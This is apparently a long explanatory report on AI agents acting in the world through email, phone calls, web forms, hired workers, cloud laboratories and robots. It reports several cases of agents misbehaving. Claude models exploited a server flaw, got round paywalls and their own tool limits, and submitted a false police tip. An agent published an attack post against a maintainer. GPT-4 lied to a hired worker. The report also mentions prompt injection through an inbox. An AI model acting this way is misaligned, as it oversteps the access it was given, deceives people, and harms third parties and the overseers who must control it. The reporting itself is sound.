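An inbox also exposes the agent to prompt injection, because anyone who knows the address can send the agent text. Anthropic warned of the same danger when it began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, credited the company for the warning, but had predicted two days earlier that nobody could build such an extension safely.

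Agents also send messages nobody asked for, even when no attacker is involved. Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took unauthorised actions, including sending emails, in Anthropic's safety tests.

Agents can also use similar APIs to publish posts, which reach more people. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Its anonymous operator later said they had not ordered or reviewed the post. Deleting a post doesn't remove the copies other people have made.

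### A phone call, turn by turn

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dental appointment. The agent calls a tool with the dentist's number and the purpose of the call, and a telephone API dials. When someone answers, the telephone company's software sends the sound to the agent's software as a continuous stream, usually 8,000 samples a second. A typical system then repeats four steps:

1. A speech recognition program turns the receptionist's words into text.
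2. Another program decides whether the receptionist has finished or only paused.
3. The language model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply.
4. A speech synthesis program turns the reply into sound, which the telephone API plays down the line.

The language model can also use tools during the phone call, for example to check the user's calendar before accepting an appointment on Tuesday at ten. If the dentist's office has an automated phone menu, the agent needs a tool that sends keypad tones.

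Timing is the main difficulty. People usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns. If speech recognition takes 0.3 seconds, the model 0.5 and speech synthesis 0.2, the receptionist waits a full second and may start talking again. Developers start each step before the previous one has finished, and stop the synthetic voice as soon as the other person interrupts. Some newer models take in and produce sound directly, which removes the conversions to and from text and preserves tone of voice. But a text transcript is easier to check for serious mistakes before the agent speaks.

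When the call ends, the agent usually receives a transcript or summary. If the speech recognition program transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", the error goes into the user's calendar unless the agent repeated the time to the other person.

Years before current models existed, Google offered Duplex, a service that called restaurants to book tables. In 2019, Google told *The New York Times* that people, rather than software, started about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the automated ones. Current models hold far better conversations, but a company can still advertise a call as automated when a person does part of the work.

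### Rules on automated calls

In the US, the main law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It generally prohibits calls to mobile phones with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented, and has similar rules for home lines. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million.

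People who receive illegal calls can also sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A company whose agent made 10,000 such calls could owe at least $5 million. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, so a court could disagree with the FCC about AI voices, although "artificial voice" describes them well.

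Congress wrote the Telephone Consumer Protection Act with telemarketers in mind, and it fits personal agents less well. Its restrictions on artificial voices mostly don't apply to business landlines, so an agent can usually call a restaurant's landline to book a table. It is less clear whether an agent can call a plumber's mobile, though a plumber who advertises the number has arguably agreed to calls about plumbing.

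### Forms whose owners never offered an API

Many offices accept requests only through a form on their website. When a person clicks "Submit", the browser sends the contents of the fields to the office's server, and a program can send the same data. Before agents, a programmer had to study each form and write a script for it, which was seldom worth doing for a form that someone would use once. An agent with a browser tool reads the labels on the page, so it can fill in a form that neither it nor its developer has seen before.

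Suppose a city lets residents report potholes. With a browser server such as Microsoft's Playwright, one of the servers behind the growth in action tools, the calls might look like this:

```text
browser_navigate   url: "https://city.example/potholes"
browser_snapshot   -> textbox "Location" [e4]
                      textbox "What is wrong?" [e5]
                      button "Submit" [e6]
browser_type       target: e4, text: "12 Elm Street"
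browser_type       target: e5, text: "Deep hole by the kerb"
browser_click      target: e6
```

The snapshot lists what is on the page, with a code for each item. Software can now call the form as it would an API, though the city never published one and may not want software to use the form. The city could require a login or add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, but both also discourage residents who have a real pothole to report.

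The report goes to the city only on the last click, so an agent can fill out the whole form and leave that click to the user. But the tool handles the last click like any other. Unless the surrounding software blocks that click, whether the agent stops before submitting depends on the model.

Agents' use of public services is hard to measure because a form that an agent fills in can look exactly like one that a resident fills in. An office that tried to count agents' submissions would probably miss many of them.

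### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of Claude doing things on real websites that it should not have done. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the incidents involved agents that had to solve problems by finding things online, and Anthropic discovered them in a review that began in July. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds:

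| What Claude did | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The flaw gave it access that the owner had not granted |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | People at the other end might have acted on it |
| Got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | The owner had limited access or set a price |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool | The limits came from the people running the agent |

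Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but said it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House.

The company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A demand for payment may look to the model much like the ordinary errors that agents are supposed to retry. Persistence explains the false police tip less well, because the form accepted the tip at once and there was no refusal to work around.

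### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, a test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police ask the public for information about killings. Claude filled in the site's form for a real case and indicated that it might know something about it, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

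The instruction in the headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) should have prevented this, but "destructive" describes the danger poorly. A false tip deletes nothing and damages no computer, so a model could follow the instruction narrowly and still waste a detective's time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Banning all form submissions would have been clearer, and blocking them in software would have been safer still.

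That is only a possible explanation. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an article written by a language model, compares the police statement with Anthropic's report and finds that neither establishes why Claude wrote the tip. It also finds that neither uses the word "eyewitness", which appeared in some press accounts.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

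The department said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. It also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *The Business Times*. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met representatives of the company.

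Anthropic said that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for Philadelphia, since no detective appears to have acted on the tip. But that was because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control caught the tip, and a more convincing tip might have got through. Fortune also reports a separate case in which Claude submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

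The delay is more worrying than the tip because Anthropic was already searching its records for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others of similar or greater severity. Yet the company did not find the Philadelphia tip until 19 days after publishing these results. Either the scan didn't cover the July test, or it rated a false form as less serious than a break-in. A search for hacking could easily miss a false tip, because filling in a form looks like normal use of a website.

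In all four break-ins, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In the Philadelphia test, by contrast, Anthropic had deliberately sent the model to live webpages. The company could have prevented both kinds of incident by running its tests on copies of websites, though copies are less realistic and take work to build.

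Restricting only the most capable models would not have helped in Philadelphia, because filing a false tip requires little more than reading a page and writing a plausible paragraph. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 lists it among the company's small, fast models, but describes it as particularly effective at using computers.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. According to Сизов, the company acknowledged that its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Customers rely on the same skills, and the suspension doesn't stop their agents from submitting forms.

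### Paying a person to act

An agent without a robot can get something moved, photographed or delivered by paying a person to do it. It posts a description, place, deadline and price on a task marketplace. A worker accepts, does the job and uploads proof, often a photograph, and the marketplace releases the money. The agent needs only a messaging tool and a way to pay, but it sees only what the worker sends back, and a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep doesn't prove that the parcel went to the right address.

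The best-known example of a model getting a person to do a task comes from a test OpenAI reported in 2023, in which a worker on the marketplace TaskRabbit solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. But the researchers running the test had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model, so the test shows that GPT-4 could write a persuasive lie to a worker, but not that it could find, hire and pay one by itself.

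In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and could request physical help by message. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves at its request, but they had agreed in advance to take part, and Claude's "email" tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents use an MCP server to search for people to hire. It soon advertised tens of thousands of registered people, but registration shows only that someone would like to be hired. *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers offered his services there and earned nothing. Much of the work he found was promotion for AI start-ups, so at least some of the early demand came from people seeking publicity for their own agents.

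Far more physical work probably comes from ordinary orders, such as the food and drinks that people in China buy through Alibaba's Qwen app. The people who prepare and deliver them usually don't need to know that software placed the order. A florist, a courier or a locksmith can receive an agent's order in the same way, so agents can get some physical work done without a marketplace built for them. Workers can still refuse a request that looks strange, but an agent could divide a harmful job into errands that each seem harmless, so that no single worker sees enough to object.

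## Running experiments in remote laboratories

Robots can do some of the physical work that an agent would otherwise have to hire people to do. According to the review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), laboratories provide some of the clearest examples because they already have instruments, written procedures and measurements. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments sent to it as software instructions. Robots mix and measure the samples, and the results come back as data, so the customer never has to visit.

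### Inside a cloud laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, runs a cloud laboratory called Nebula, which it describes as the world's largest autonomous laboratory. Nebula consists of carts that each hold one instrument, such as a centrifuge, an incubator or a plate reader, which measures how brightly samples glow. A robotic arm on each cart loads the instrument, and a magnetic track carries samples between carts. The service offered more than 70 instruments when Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened it to outside customers in March. In October, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced the addition of an instrument that takes detailed images of cells.

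The samples travel in plastic plates of a standard size, often with 96 or 384 small wells. A scientist can therefore describe many experiments by listing which liquids go into which wells, how long to keep the plate warm and what to measure afterwards. Ginkgo's control software, Catalyst, moves the plates between instruments and can manage many experiments at once.

Drug companies have long used robots to repeat one test thousands of times. On Ginkgo Bioworks' August earnings call (2026), chief executive Jason Kelly said that such systems can't run a new experiment from a published paper the next day. By his estimate, more than 95% of drug companies' research spending still goes to work at ordinary lab benches. Kelly's company sells an alternative, but his explanation is plausible, because a robot that does only one test doesn't help much when a scientist needs a different one each week.

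Customers have been able to rent such laboratories since the mid-2010s, when Emerald Cloud Lab and Transcriptic (later part of Strateos) began selling remote experiments. Emerald's customers write experiments in the company's own command language and can send in their own samples.

Researchers began using language models for this work in 2023 with Coscientist, a system that gave GPT-4 tools for searching scientific papers and equipment manuals, running code and controlling laboratory instruments. GPT-4 could look up an instrument's commands in the manuals instead of guessing them. Coscientist's developers tested it on six tasks, including improving a reaction that uses palladium to join two molecules. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the system as semi-autonomous and points out that laboratories had run automated cycles of experiment and analysis before they used language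 models, so the models were only part of what made this work possible.

### A cheaper recipe for a glowing protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo published a much larger experiment in February 2026. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without growing living cells. Staff break open bacteria and keep the contents, called the lysate, which include the machinery cells use to make proteins. They then add DNA that encodes the desired protein, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another in ways that are hard to predict, so finding a good recipe takes a lot of trial and error.

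The test protein was a standard one that glows green, which let the robots estimate how much of it each well had made from its brightness. The work went in a loop:

1. GPT-5 designed a plate with 78 different recipes, each in four wells. The remaining wells were for calibration and controls.
2. A validation program checked that the robots could carry out the design.
3. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually kept the plate warm for about 20 hours, and measured the glow.
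4. Software sent the results back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a laboratory notebook entry and designed more plates.

The validation program used a schema, like the ones that define the arguments of an ordinary tool call. A much simplified design, with invented names and amounts, might read:

```json
{
  "plate_format": 384,
  "samples": [
    {
      "id": "recipe_01",
      "replicates": 4,
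      "reagents_nl": {
        "ribose": 1400,
        "glucose": 150,
        "buffer": 900,
        "water": 8550
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The amounts are in nanolitres, or billionths of a litre. Each well held 20,000 nanolitres, of which the lysate, the DNA and a basic buffer took up 9,000, so the ingredients GPT-5 chose had to fit into the remaining 11,000. The program also rejected ingredients that weren't in stock and amounts outside the permitted range. Enough designs failed these checks that the team generated twice as many as it needed.

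GPT-5 chose the ingredients, but Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the instruments, so the model in effect filled in a form. Smith and colleagues chose this arrangement so that GPT-5 would work on biology instead of debugging robot code. It probably also explains why the team found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed over the six rounds.

In one design, GPT-5 tried to reduce the fixed amount of buffer to make room for more ingredients, which overfilled the wells. The team then added a check for this. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that divided by a million instead of a thousand, and the robots filled every well with little besides two sugars. This design passed validation because the program checked only whether the robots could make a mixture, not whether the mixture made sense.

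### Six rounds in six months

| Round | Plates | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from | Measurements too noisy at first |
| 1 | 32 | It received the data from round 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients it had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 48 | It got a computer, the internet, more data and a key paper. Staff improved the DNA and the lysate | A large improvement in both |
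| 4 | 62 | Little | Further improvement in both |
| 5 | 128 | The team graded GPT-5's reasoning to choose among designs | Similar cost per litre, higher yield |

At first, results from wells with identical recipes often varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 noted the problem in its notebook entries, and Ginkgo's staff fixed it manually, diluting some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately and changing others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation fell to 17%. Without these repairs, GPT-5 would have had trouble distinguishing better recipes from chance variation.

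GPT-5 also requested so many new ingredients in the notebooks that the team asked it to rank them. The team then bought the ones it could find, and several ended up in the best recipes. The model had suggested some of the ingredients in the previous best recipe, by Olsen and colleagues, before the team showed it that paper. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, that "the really wild moment" was first seeing a notebook entry written by the model.

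It is hard to tell what caused the improvement in round 3. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that GPT-5 set the new record within three rounds of getting a computer, a browser and the relevant papers. But just before round 3, Ginkgo's staff had switched to a different DNA template and a better way of preparing lysate. Smith and colleagues credit all these changes together, and the experiment's design doesn't separate their effects.

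The whole project tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. Since most recipes went into four wells, it produced almost 150,000 data points. The six rounds used 480 of the plates. According to the paper, they tested 29,527 recipes, but its figures for the individual rounds add up to 28,008.

### Where the savings came from

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698. Its yield was 27% higher, at 3.04 grams per litre compared with 2.39.

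The protein cost less per gram both because a litre of the mixture cost less and because each litre produced more protein. The published figures imply that the cost of a litre fell by about $390, from $1,676 to roughly $1,280. About $330 of that came from using less lysate and DNA, the two most expensive components. The standard set-up put the same amount of each into every well, so people, not GPT-5, probably made that part of the saving possible. GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that gave a high yield with less lysate, which is a real achievement, but crediting it with the whole 40% cost reduction overstates its contribution.

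The record also came from small tubes that staff handled by hand. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. Another of GPT-5's recipes cost slightly more in tubes, at $430 a gram, but yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the plates. That is nearly three times the estimate for the previous best. This recipe may be more useful to other automated laboratories, although its results varied a lot between wells.

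Smith and colleagues took the previous best figures from Olsen and colleagues' publication, so differences between the two laboratories may account for some of the gap. They also didn't compare the language model with a conventional optimisation program designing plates for the same robots. Scientists had used machine learning on this problem for years, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much the language model added. All the authors were current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work.

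The biggest limitation is that GPT-5 optimised the recipe for one protein. When the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 others, six appeared clearly in a standard test and a more sensitive test detected nine. These tests didn't establish that the recipe makes other proteins more cheaply than earlier recipes do. The green protein is also unusually quick to measure, since a machine can do it in seconds. A loop like this would run much more slowly if each result took a month or needed an expert's judgement.

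The experiments required substantial human work. Smith and colleagues say that human intervention was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their list of contributions also includes making lysate, building the DNA, writing the robots' procedures, monitoring the laboratory remotely and doing the manual tests. OpenAI acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators.

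### Giving the model more control

Later work in 2026 has mostly tried to let models do more of what Ginkgo's staff did. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that turns a scientist's plain-language request into a procedure for a whole automated laboratory. The agent produced a working procedure on the first attempt 97% of the time, but this result comes from three simulated laboratories. In a study cited by *LabApprentice* (2026), agents could call the workstations of a real automated chemistry laboratory, but experts judged only 24.9% of 607 procedures executable.

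The two studies set different tasks and judged success differently, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much harder a real laboratory is. A real laboratory is still likely to be harder, because a simulator includes only the problems its programmers thought of, and they may have missed some, such as an ingredient clogging a dispenser.

*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) addresses the problem of models writing commands that ignore an instrument's specifications. One model translates the written procedure and a second checks the translation. This could catch errors that a fixed schema misses, such as a plate full of sugar, but the second model can make mistakes too.

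Other systems learn from their own attempts on physical equipment. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that stores lessons from earlier runs and uses them in later ones without retraining the model. The agent in *LabApprentice*, from November, keeps the code it writes for the instruments and revises it on a real bench. These systems are meant to operate equipment more reliably, whereas GPT-5's task at Ginkgo was to find a better recipe on equipment that already worked. An agent that could do both would need much less help from staff, though someone would still have to supply the materials.

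### Novices at the bench

Scientists have also tested how well inexperienced people do laboratory work when a model advises them. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the question seemed urgent because in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

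*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells, that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

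The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models may have helped people in the trial. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without it, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate disadvantage) to 2.62 (a large advantage).

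So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates the team observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' experiences help explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. The models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, a mistake that beginners couldn't easily spot. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

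Novices with models do much better when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models outperformed those with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. The contrast suggests that much of the difficulty in Hong and colleagues' trial came from the practical skill it required, although the questions in the two studies also differed.

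The models used in the trial are now well over a year old. Participants could use GPT-5, the model that designed Ginkgo's plates, only in the trial's last two weeks. Current models would probably give fewer wrong answers and could interpret photographs of cells better, but it is less clear how quickly they could teach someone to keep a sample free of contamination.

The two studies differed in more than the use of robots instead of beginners. Professional staff supported Ginkgo's robots, and GPT-5 was improving a known recipe, while the beginners had to learn five techniques from scratch. The comparison therefore can't establish that GPT-5 succeeded because of the robots. Neither study tested how useful a model's knowledge is in a working automated laboratory without skilled help. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory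 work.

### Ordering an experiment

The service that Ginkgo opened in March makes some of those tools available to people without a laboratory. Customers can describe an experiment in ordinary language, and an AI assistant called EstiMate assesses whether the robots can do it and gives a price. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* covers the launch, when the service had three certified procedures. By July, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* listed 14, including:

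| Order | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a cell-free mixture can make a protein | $39 a sample | 5 to 10 days |
| Make, purify and measure a protein in a cell-free mixture | $159 a sample | 8 to 12 days |
| Make and purify a protein in bacteria | $199 a sample | Up to 3 weeks |
| Prepare to detect a new molecule | $799 a molecule | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Draw a picture in fluorescent proteins | $25 a plate | 5 to 7 days |

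The same page has instructions for AI agents. An agent requests the list of services, then submits an order with the customer's email address, the chosen procedure and the required details. Ginkgo's API returns a link to a checkout page, where the customer can pay. An agent with a suitable payment tool might also be able to pay.

At these prices, checking 100 protein designs would cost $3,900, which many small companies could afford. The wait is more of an obstacle. If each round takes at least five days, an agent can run at most about six rounds a month, however quickly it analyses the data. The services on offer are also mainly for making and measuring proteins, so most laboratory work still isn't available this way.

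Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported in August that Nebula had grown to more than 100 robots, while the company's quarterly revenue had fallen 48% from a year earlier, to $20 million. It attributed the drop mainly to ending some older research programmes, so the revenue figures are weak evidence about demand for the cloud laboratory. Ginkgo is still committing heavily to the laboratory. It sold its biosecurity business in April and plans to move all its research services onto Nebula and close its traditional benches.

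Some customers prefer to own their automated laboratories. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that Novo is buying an autonomous laboratory for its own researchers in Massachusetts. Ginkgo is also building a 97-instrument laboratory for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for $47 million, or nearly half a million dollars per instrument.

Public money may widen access further. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) first proposed spending up to $100 million on a network of laboratories that scientists could program remotely. It has since awarded $380 million to 20 teams. Caltech, Northwestern and the University of Maryland have chosen Ginkgo to build their laboratories.

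### Checking the customer and the order

A laboratory that accepts orders from strangers needs to know who they are and what they want to make. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) requires customers to describe their samples truthfully and lets them send or create only materials suitable for a laboratory at biosafety level 2, which excludes the most dangerous infectious agents. Emerald must certify any potentially hazardous substance that is new to its system before accepting it. The company can inspect experiments, refuse them for any reason and permanently ban customers.

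Emerald's terms also state that the laboratory "may be used only by a human being" through its interface and APIs. The terms date from October 2023, before agents were in common use, and don't make clear whether a customer may let an agent call those APIs. Ginkgo, by contrast, invites agents to order. Its ordering instructions don't describe any checks on customers or on the DNA sequences they submit, though the company may still carry out such checks.

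Companies that make synthetic DNA have a longer history of screening to keep people from using their products to make dangerous viruses or toxins. They check whether the customer is legitimate and compare the order with a list of sequences of concern. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) traces these practices to an industry group's efforts in 2009 and US government recommendations in 2010. In 2023, the government expanded its definition of a sequence of concern and strengthened its recommendations.

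A later US framework added a financial incentive. As of April 2025, companies that wanted to sell DNA to federally funded customers had to follow the framework and attest that they did, either publicly or to the customer and the funding agency (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Providers*, 2025). In May 2025, a presidential order called for officials to revise or replace the framework.

At the time, the framework covered selling DNA but not running experiments, and it relied on federal funding for its leverage. A cloud laboratory that buys DNA for its customers may benefit from its supplier's screening, but the supplier may see only the laboratory's name on the order. In that case, the laboratory is in the best position to check who the customer is. If an agent placed the order, the laboratory would need to identify the person or institution behind the agent, and an email address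 and a successful payment are weak evidence of who that is.

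## Controlling robots, drones, buildings and machines

The robot arms in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory stay on their carts and handle plates of a standard size. Other robots may have to find a cup on a cluttered table or stay upright on a wet floor, which requires much faster corrections than a language model can make. Engineers therefore put other software between the model and the motors.

### From a goal to a motor

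Suppose a user asks a household robot to bring the red cup from the kitchen. The work usually divides into three layers:

| Layer | What it does | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Works out which cup the user means and calls a named skill, such as "pick up" | Every few seconds |
| Planner or trained motion model | Turns the skill into a path for the legs, arm and hand | Several times a second or more |
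| Fast controller | Adjusts each motor to follow the path and keep the robot balanced | Often hundreds of times a second |

The bottom layer of a drone's control system is the flight controller, which keeps the drone level without input from a pilot. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) compares it to the part of the brain that keeps a sleeping person breathing.

An agent can call these layers much as it calls any other tool. 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* describes how a Stanford team packaged the controls of a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, as an API for GPT-6. Spatial memory supports navigation, camera feedback guides the hand, and a whole-body controller carries out the movement.

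The layer at which a model controls a robot makes a large difference. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on several robots, most of them simulated. No model ever got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor when it had to control the joints, write a controller or train one from scratch. But the models completed simple navigation tasks when they could send a four-legged robot commands such as "forward" and "turn" and leave the walking to a ready-made controller. The best model averaged 54 out of 100 across eleven such tasks.

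Even then, the models often lost track of the robot's position. One real robot dog caught its leg in a small bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before staff stopped it. The model had detected the bin but assessed it as out of the way. The walking controller didn't prevent this because it was designed to keep the robot upright, and the robot did not fall.

### Why delay matters for a drone but not a thermostat

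Berman and colleagues calculate that balancing a legged robot in real time would take a command about every 12 milliseconds. The language models they used took 2.5 to 5 seconds per command when they didn't reason first. The researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next command, because otherwise the robot would have fallen over before the command arrived.

The acceptable delay between commands depends on how far things can go wrong in that time. A drone flying at 2 metres a second covers 5 to 10 metres during a delay of 2.5 to 5 seconds. A living room takes many minutes to warm by one degree, so nobody would notice if a thermostat command arrived a minute late.

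A model can avoid the delay by writing the control program before the flight. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a test in which publicly available models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others wrote software that let a cheap drone follow a person around a house by face recognition. The drone ran on that software during the flight, so the time the models took to write it didn't matter. But a finished program can't draw on the model's judgement when something unexpected happens.

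Another way is to give the flight controller a destination and let it handle the flying. PX4, a widely used open-source flight controller, requires any outside program steering the drone to send at least two messages a second. If the messages stop, the drone falls back on a preset action such as hovering or landing. A language model that answers every five seconds can't meet this requirement directly, so developers add a small program that repeats the latest instruction between answers. The repeated messages meet the requirement, but the drone may then be following an instruction that is out of date.

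Faster models also help. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that responds in under a second and can judge timing, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. In tests of such timing, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, which could be enough to overfill a small cup.

### Calling an API or producing the motion

Some models are trained to output robot motion directly, while others work through separate control programs. *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes one of each kind, both introduced by Google in 2025. Gemini Robotics is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Gemini Robotics-ER reasons about objects and space, and roboticists connect it to their own control programs.

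A VLA learns mainly from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers then train a model on the recordings. He had expected spreading peanut butter and inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to do both with more demonstrations, using only cameras.

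Berman and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Language models that directed the arm's hand themselves completed at most 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But on familiar tasks, they all did worse than the VLA alone because they overrode movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that the VLA failed alone, some of the language models helped a little, but only Claude Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

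The language models struggled partly because they had trouble seeing exactly where things were. Mythos Preview's success rate at directing the arm rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks when it was given a pointer that reported which object was at a chosen spot in the image and how far away it was.

Those results date from July, and general models have since improved quickly. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests on a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells data for AI training. GPT-6 Astra steered the arms from camera images and succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose among predefined motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the easier test, possibly because the text left out too much. Berman and colleagues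 also found that newer models did slightly worse when a written description replaced the camera image. But each of Astra's attempts at steering cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust for the model's delay.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks two general language models first and second among robot-control systems across many benchmarks, ahead of every model designed for robots. The best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on a quarter of the tasks in five benchmarks in August, and on 43% of them by November. Playground still describes robots as slow and says most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

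### Homes and buildings

Home devices are the easiest machines for an agent to control, since their makers already offer APIs for phone apps and voice assistants. Home Assistant, free software that connects devices from many makers, can act as an MCP server. An agent could turn down the heating with a call like this simplified one:

```json
{
  "name": "HassClimateSetTemperature",
  "arguments": {
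    "area": "Living room",
    "temperature": 19
  }
}
```

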